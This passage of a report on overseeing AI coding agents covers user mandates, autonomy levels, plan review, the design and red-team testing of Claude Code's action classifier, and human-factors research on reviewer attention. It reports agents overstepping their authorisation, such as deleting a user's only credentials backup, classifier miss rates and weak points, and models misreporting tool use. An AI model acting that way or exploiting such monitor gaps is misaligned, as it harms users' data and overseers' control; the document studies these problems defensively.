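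A short statement of what the user has authorised can make an agent much less likely to overstep. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only backup of some live credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. When the researchers removed the explicit statement of consent from a set of scenarios, the share of Claude Code runs with an unauthorised action rose from 0% to 17.1%. The agent's design also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for the other three agents.

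Yang and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions also help the models that review an agent's actions. In their earlier test, most violations broke rules that the user had never stated. They added one sentence to each request that limited the task by environment, owner and project, then had the reviewing models judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved: before | After | Legitimate actions blocked: before | After |
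|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger reviewing model without the added sentence did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on any action that reached Claude Code's second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

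The sentence also changed what the agents did. In the original runs, 91 of the 384 maintenance tasks ended with a forbidden change. When the agents repeated all 384 tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions.

This is close to the best a written limit could achieve, because the researchers derived each sentence from the answer key. An employee who didn't know about the colleague's receipts would not think to mention the card number.

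The reviewer also needs the facts the limit refers to. In the taxi example, a model given only "submit taxi-3.jpg, $42" cannot determine whose card paid for the ride. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with commands that cancelled a computing job by its number. Even with the limits stated, models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the results of the agent's earlier steps, and 4% with them.

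### The user's role while the agent works

A mandate also has to settle how much the user will take part. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
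| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies missing information and approves or refuses consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent off |

At level 2, for example, the employee could file the rejected hotel claim personally. A level 3 agent would ask how the employee wanted to handle it, while a level 4 agent would choose a solution and ask the employee to approve or reject it. A level 5 agent would resolve it on its own.

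Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a simple one whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised. The levels describe how much the user is involved and don't limit what the agent can access or do, so a level 4 agent with access to one folder may be much safer than a level 3 agent with access to the whole company's files.

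Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate. A company could learn from the certificate what role the agent leaves for the user, but not whether the user performs it well. Level 4 in particular relies on approvals, and they leave open how to keep people from approving without thinking.

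Approvers have more influence if they can change the proposed action. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two ways its agent software can pause for approval. With *user confirmation*, a person answers yes or no to a permission prompt. With *return of control*, the agent hands the action over without carrying it out, and the surrounding application can let a person change the details, run further checks or reject it.

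Suppose the agent proposes to claim $200 for the hotel. With confirmation, the employee can refuse, but the agent may then propose another workaround. With return of control, the employee can change the amount to $260 and request an exception to the cap. This helps only if the employee knows what the claim should contain, and someone who approves without reading would probably return it unchanged.

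### Plans as authorisation documents

The employee's mandate sets limits but leaves many choices about method to the agent. If the agent writes a plan first, the user can review those choices before work starts. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review such plans. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow, because the agent had missed a restriction deep in another team's documentation.

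The Waypoint system is meant to produce plans that a person can meaningfully authorise. The agent first states what the work includes and excludes, and which sources it examined or could not reach. It then lists its assumptions and says whether each one rests on the existing code, an outside source, a check it will run later or nothing. For important decisions, it gives the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with success criteria, some of which a test can check and some of which only a person can judge.

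The user can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, and then send the plan back for revision. The agent may begin only after the user accepts the plan. As it works, the agent attaches evidence to each criterion it marks as met. Waypoint keeps the accepted plan for comparison.

Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. Participants made 83 requests with Waypoint and 54 without it, and more of the Waypoint requests concerned what the software should do or how to verify it. Participants also felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed when they used Waypoint.

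They were more willing to authorise a plan but did not do significantly better on a comprehension quiz. This may be a warning sign, since Grunde-McLaughlin's redesigned interface also made people more confident when they had missed an error. But the quiz had only three questions, and two of them were about the unfamiliar code, not the plan itself.

Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans and checked whether they met the requirements that participants had added. The agents met 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary planning. Six of the seven failures with ordinary planning concerned how the work was to be done (promised tests, final checks or working in stages). One of these implementations passed every test of the requested features even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

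The two sets of requirements differed, and Waypoint also told agents to check each criterion as they worked. Those instructions may therefore have contributed more to the better results than the human review did. The agents also worked longer with Waypoint (21.7 minutes versus 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 versus $3.29). The extra time and expense may be justified for a large or risky change, but hardly for fixing a typo.

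### How an action classifier decides

Applying some clauses requires judgement when no person is available. Anthropic's engineering account explains how the action classifier in Claude Code supplies that judgement.

When the agent proposes an action, the software first checks whether it needs review. Tools that can only read or search run without review, as do actions allowed by the user's own narrow permission rules. Edits to files inside the project also skip review because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Other actions, including most typed commands and anything that reaches the internet, go to the classifier.

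The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without the results, the classifier can lack information it needs, as Yang and colleagues' cancelled jobs show. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell where it came from.

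The review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons before deciding. It checks the action against more than twenty types of forbidden behaviour, such as destroying data or weakening security, then looks for exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised the action. It must judge a command by its real effect, so an agent can't hide a deletion by putting it in a script. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

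If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present.

Ordinarily, a clear instruction from the user can justify an action that the classifier would otherwise block. Anthropic has since added hard prohibitions that no instruction can override, such as a ban on sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this must switch out of the mode that uses the classifier or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

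Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of the 52 cases that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

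In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Specifying precisely what the agent may do therefore helps the classifier as well as the agent.

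### What the adversarial tests measured

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to find more of the classifier's weaknesses. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

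Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the examples it had been shown. The 7% miss rate comes from attacks that Apollo designed to find weak points, which were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted. It also includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. It therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses in everyday use.

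The rate in real use could be higher or lower. Subtle everyday mistakes may be harder to recognise than attacks, since the classifier missed 17% of Anthropic's real cases and more than half of the forbidden actions in Yang and colleagues' independent test. These tests used different versions and kinds of action, so they do not show a trend.

A miss rate also doesn't show how much harm gets through, because that depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that misses 7% lets 7 dangerous actions through in every million. If one in 100 is dangerous, it lets 700 through.

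Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But even without it, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's recent models had succeeded on average, so there was little room for improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable on its own, and the equivalent reviewer in Codex cut successful attacks on it from 19.0% to 5.8%.

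### Objections to setting limits in advance

A mandate does not need to list every case that an agent will meet if it forbids whatever it does not allow and requires the agent to stop when something unexpected happens. Nobody can write a complete list. The employee did not foresee the colleague's receipts, and a longer mandate would still have omitted something else. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added stated the conditions that a permitted target had to meet, without naming individual files or jobs.

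When an agent is forbidden to do anything not explicitly allowed, the person or program that sets the limits may leave out something the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) had models choose the permissions for each task. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. The agent must then ask for more access or fail. Stopping conditions also work only if something detects that they have been met. Software can detect a rejected claim, but an agent that misreads a 7 as a 1 will not detect any reason to ask.

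Broad rules can also cancel narrow ones. Many Claude Code users have let the agent run any Python program, and a rule against deleting files then does little because a Python program can delete them. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules to suspend in classifier mode is incomplete. AWS recommends tying every standing permission to a specific command, type of input or resource, and never approving all future actions of one type. In the expense task, the safest approach is to give the agent an account that cannot edit old claims, because then a careless permission in the agent's settings cannot restore that ability.

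The third objection, that automated review only moves the user's trust from one model to another, is partly true. Among the products that Yang and colleagues tested, Qwen Code used the same model to act and to review, so the reviewer could miss the same problems as the agent. Even when the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

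Still, the reviewer has a narrower job than the agent, and in Anthropic's design it is never shown the agent's arguments. In Anthropic's experiment, it also stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But it is better to use a model only where fixed rules won't work. AWS advises companies to let fixed rules decide which actions need human approval, because hostile text could lead a model to rate a dangerous action as safe. A $1,500 limit in the expense system holds however persuasive the text is, but a fixed rule cannot decide whether a dinner was personal.

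## Tests of ways to keep supervisors attentive and skilled

Someone still has to decide whether the dinner was personal, and that person must pay attention and know what to look for. Researchers have tested several ways to help people do both. Most of the trials involved simulated machines or single pieces of advice, not AI agents, and few lasted more than a day.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

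People who have only seen a machine succeed may not act on a warning that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing failures during training works better than a warning alone. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

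In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% and 18% overlooked it. The warned students seem to have learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training.

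The training did not reduce commission errors. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment described in the paper had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Someone learning to supervise an expense agent should therefore see it both overlook a duplicate receipt and make a wrong recommendation, such as splitting a hotel charge.

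A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Similarly, some of Dissanayake's programmers produced output that exposed a defect but did not recognise the defect. Training therefore also has to cover how to interpret the evidence.

This training is fairly short, with a four-hour session of manual practice on one day and three 20-minute units with the aid on another. But only 23 students completed the experiment, and they were tested straight after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasts for months. The closest evidence involving AI agents is that the programmers in Dissanayake's study resolved more silent defects after they learned how well their earlier solutions had performed, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

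### Taking the task back for a while

Another remedy is to give the automated task back to the person at intervals. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants did the same manual tasks as in the 1993 experiment on complacency, while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The engine task stayed automated for everyone else.

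All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After two of the groups did the engine task manually for ten minutes, they caught significantly more failures than the people whose engine task had stayed automated.

People did the task themselves, without automation, for ten minutes of a 90-minute experiment. The improvement in their monitoring lasted through the remaining 40 minutes or so, but the experiment could not show how soon they would need to do the task again. Giving the task back only to people who are monitoring poorly saves time, but it requires a way to measure how well people are monitoring.

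The supervisor of an expense agent could file every tenth receipt by hand. This might remind them what a normal claim looks like, but receipts vary, whereas the engine task was the same each time. Filing ten routine taxi fares would teach the supervisor little about a hotel charge that exceeds the cap.

### A second person, or a duty to answer for the result

In Skitka's second experiment, the average miss rate was 31%, and the 48 pairs did no better than the 48 people who worked alone. If two people each miss 31% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault only about 10% of the time.

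The second person in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring, but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Skitka mentions social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as a reason why a second person might not help. The experiment could not separate the effect of social loafing from that of being distracted by the arithmetic. It is a fair test of a colleague who glances over while doing other work, but not of someone who reviews the same evidence separately with no other task. A separate review would double the labour.

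Some groups also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, which made no difference. Compared with ordinary training, explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, because people who knew about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

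Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability in two groups and reported that it helped those who perceived themselves as accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

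However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did better, but they may have been more careful people. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that they were responsible for a hiring decision did not help either, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

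Pilots are already accountable for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. People who feel responsible also need to know what to check, and the separate ratings gave people something to examine. An employer can easily tell people they are accountable, which makes it tempting to do that instead of giving them better information.

### Making people think before they approve

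A cognitive forcing function slows people down before they accept an AI's answer, for example by withholding it until they have committed to a view. Buçinca and colleagues brought the idea into research on AI advice in 2021. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises that work as showing that cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

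Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing methods reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and this was particularly true for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and they relied on them least when they saw the complete solution.

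*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to supervising an agent. The researchers asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

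People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who imagined a step failing accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions did not significantly help either. The questions did not make the tasks noticeably more demanding. Participants thought that imagining a failed step was more helpful, although it worked less well.

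The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It associates the question about assumptions with less accurate feedback than no question at all (odds ratio 0.45). But it also reverses the result for faulty plans, on which people were less accurate in the raw figures and more accurate in the adjusted ones. The statistical model may have estimated the odds of a wrong answer, which the paper then reported as the odds of a right one. The two analyses would then agree and the question would look helpful, but this can't be confirmed from the paper.

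Requiring extra effort can also discourage people from correcting the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an AI error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. A permission prompt creates the same problem if "allow" takes one click but "refuse" requires a written reason. The extra step should come before approval, and refusing should be easy.

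Before seeing the agent's claim, a supervisor could write down how they expect the hotel charge to appear. A supervisor who wrote "$260, lodging, over the cap" would be more likely to notice a $60 meal in the claim. Doing this for every receipt would take the supervisor nearly as long as filing them, so it makes sense only for a few important actions.

### Planting faults to measure attention

An employer can also measure a supervisor's attention by planting faults in ordinary work. Airport security has long used a version called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test.

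An agent's supervisor could get an occasional false proposal, such as a claim for a receipt that the agent has already filed, which the software would block either way. The share of planted faults that the supervisor approves is an estimate of their miss rate. To find out how many faults to plant, let *m* be the expected miss rate and *E* the margin of error:

number of planted faults = 1.96² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *E*²

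If the company expects a miss rate of 20% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs about 62 planted faults (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1², where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence). If the supervisor misses 12 of the 62, the estimated miss rate is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 31% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

The company can then estimate how many real faults the supervisor missed. If the supervisor caught 8 real faults in the same period, that was probably about 81% of them, so there were about 10 in all and 2 were missed. The ends of the interval give a range of one to four missed faults. That range doesn't allow for chance variation in the 8 itself.

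This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Catching a command to erase a whole disk doesn't show whether a supervisor would notice a split receipt. A supervisor who answers 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, needs 62 working days to produce the estimate above. Planting five a day takes less than three weeks, but people miss fewer faults when faults are common, so the estimate may be too favourable. Even someone who catches all 30 planted faults could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%.

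Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 hired testers shows that planting a dangerous command is feasible with an AI agent. Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment measured the group's miss rate and not any individual's. It also did not test whether people become more careful when they know that some prompts are tests.

### Breaks and rotation

Regular breaks should help if attention falls with time on the task. Mackworth's clock experiments support this, as does the later experiment in which people responded faster after an interruption. Supervisors can also rotate between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The 1996 flight simulation is some evidence for the second kind of rotation.

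Breaks are easier to arrange for an agent's supervisor than for a radar operator, because many agents can wait. Rotation takes more time, because each new supervisor has to find out what the agent has done and assumed so far. If supervisors rotate every half hour and each handover takes five minutes, handovers take up a sixth of the time.

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that limiting prompts per session might help, but nobody tested this by giving breaks to a random subset of the testers. An employer could run such a trial by planting faults and counting how many supervisors miss with and without breaks. The trial would need about 200 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. Each group would also need enough supervisors that one careless person would not decide the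 result.

### Whether skills fade

The remedies so far deal mainly with attention during a session. Bainbridge predicted that skills would also fade over months and years. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that may become cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, when working without AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before AI became routine. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

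The study was retrospective and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so detection might have fallen even without AI. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, and the season changed. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for some differences, but they could not adjust for everything.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

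| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its performance before AI, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

This result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio's 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not clearly helped these doctors, so they may have relied on it less than the Polish doctors did. The Norwegian doctors had also agreed to take part in a study, which may have kept them careful. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Like the Polish study, this one had no group that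 worked without AI throughout.

AI might even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it. But their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without AI and compares it to pilots flying without autopilot. The colonoscopy studies did not test such practice, and the 1996 flight simulation showed only that a spell of manual work improves monitoring soon afterwards. Skills are also easier to keep in colonoscopy than in most work, because the doctor still does the whole examination, while an accountant whose agent files the expenses may stop filing them altogether.

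### An inventory of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies in six groups. They label two as their own new ideas: tracking whether supervisors still ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's style changes as its supervisor tires. They cite earlier research for most of the others, but that research did not necessarily test the remedy. In the table, an asterisk marks remedies that researchers have tried with AI agents.

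| Group | Some trial evidence | Proposals, or indirect evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Committing to a view first; choosing when to see the AI's answer; questions about assumptions; verification before risky actions* | |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do*; automated checks*; clearer interfaces* | Reviewing related actions as one batch |
| Monitoring behaviour | Planted faults, as a measure of misses*; comparing an agent's reports with its logs* | Tracking review times, refusals, requests for evidence and the agent's style; a second agent that watches for a tired supervisor |
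| Training | Teaching people which errors to expect | Regular work without AI; learning to notice one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Breaks; rotation | Shifts for long tasks |
| Roles | Rewards for accuracy | Choosing supervisors with the right expertise; excluding people who benefit from an approval |

Not every remedy tested in a trial has been shown to work. Trials of friction had conflicting results, and many dangerous actions still got through when verification prompts were used. The evidence for breaks comes from studies of people watching for simple signals.

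Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining remedies. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted faults and audits can still work when the supervisor's judgement is poor at the moment of approval, because they do not depend on it. This is a good reason to use them alongside friction, which requires the supervisor to think. But combinations need their own tests, since Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking two questions.

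### Dislike, surveillance and adaptation

Friction is unpopular, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may prefer systems they can over-rely on. A company that sells an agent therefore has a reason to leave friction out. Using it sparingly would reduce the annoyance. Asking a 20-second question before each of 100 actions takes 33 minutes, but asking it before only the five riskiest takes less than two. Someone then has to identify those five, and a mistake leaves a risky action without the question.

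Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and they warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. If an employer rewards long review times, for example, supervisors can leave a prompt open while they read their email. Mitchell and colleagues propose only further work on these trade-offs.

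Planted faults are harder to game than review times and can be less intrusive. If ten supervisors each see seven planted faults, the company has 70 results and can estimate the team's miss rate without keeping individual scores. But without those scores, it cannot tell which supervisor needs a break or more training. Having no monitoring is also risky, as shown by Uber, which recorded its operators but did not watch the recordings.

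Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that these problems will pass as people get used to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise during a multi-step plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people, and that one study found better reasoning made models more likely to invent or misreport tool use. They also cite people's own reports of struggling to stay attentive, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

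The reports and the essay study are weak evidence against adaptation, because neither measured whether people caught fewer errors. The experiments suggest that people adapt to failures they find out about. The warned students in Bahner's experiment were much more alert after the aid had missed one fault. But experience with agents made no detectable difference to whether the programmers in Dissanayake's study found silent defects, which can go unnoticed through months of use. Planted faults and audits could supply some of the missing feedback, if employers tell supervisors what they missed.
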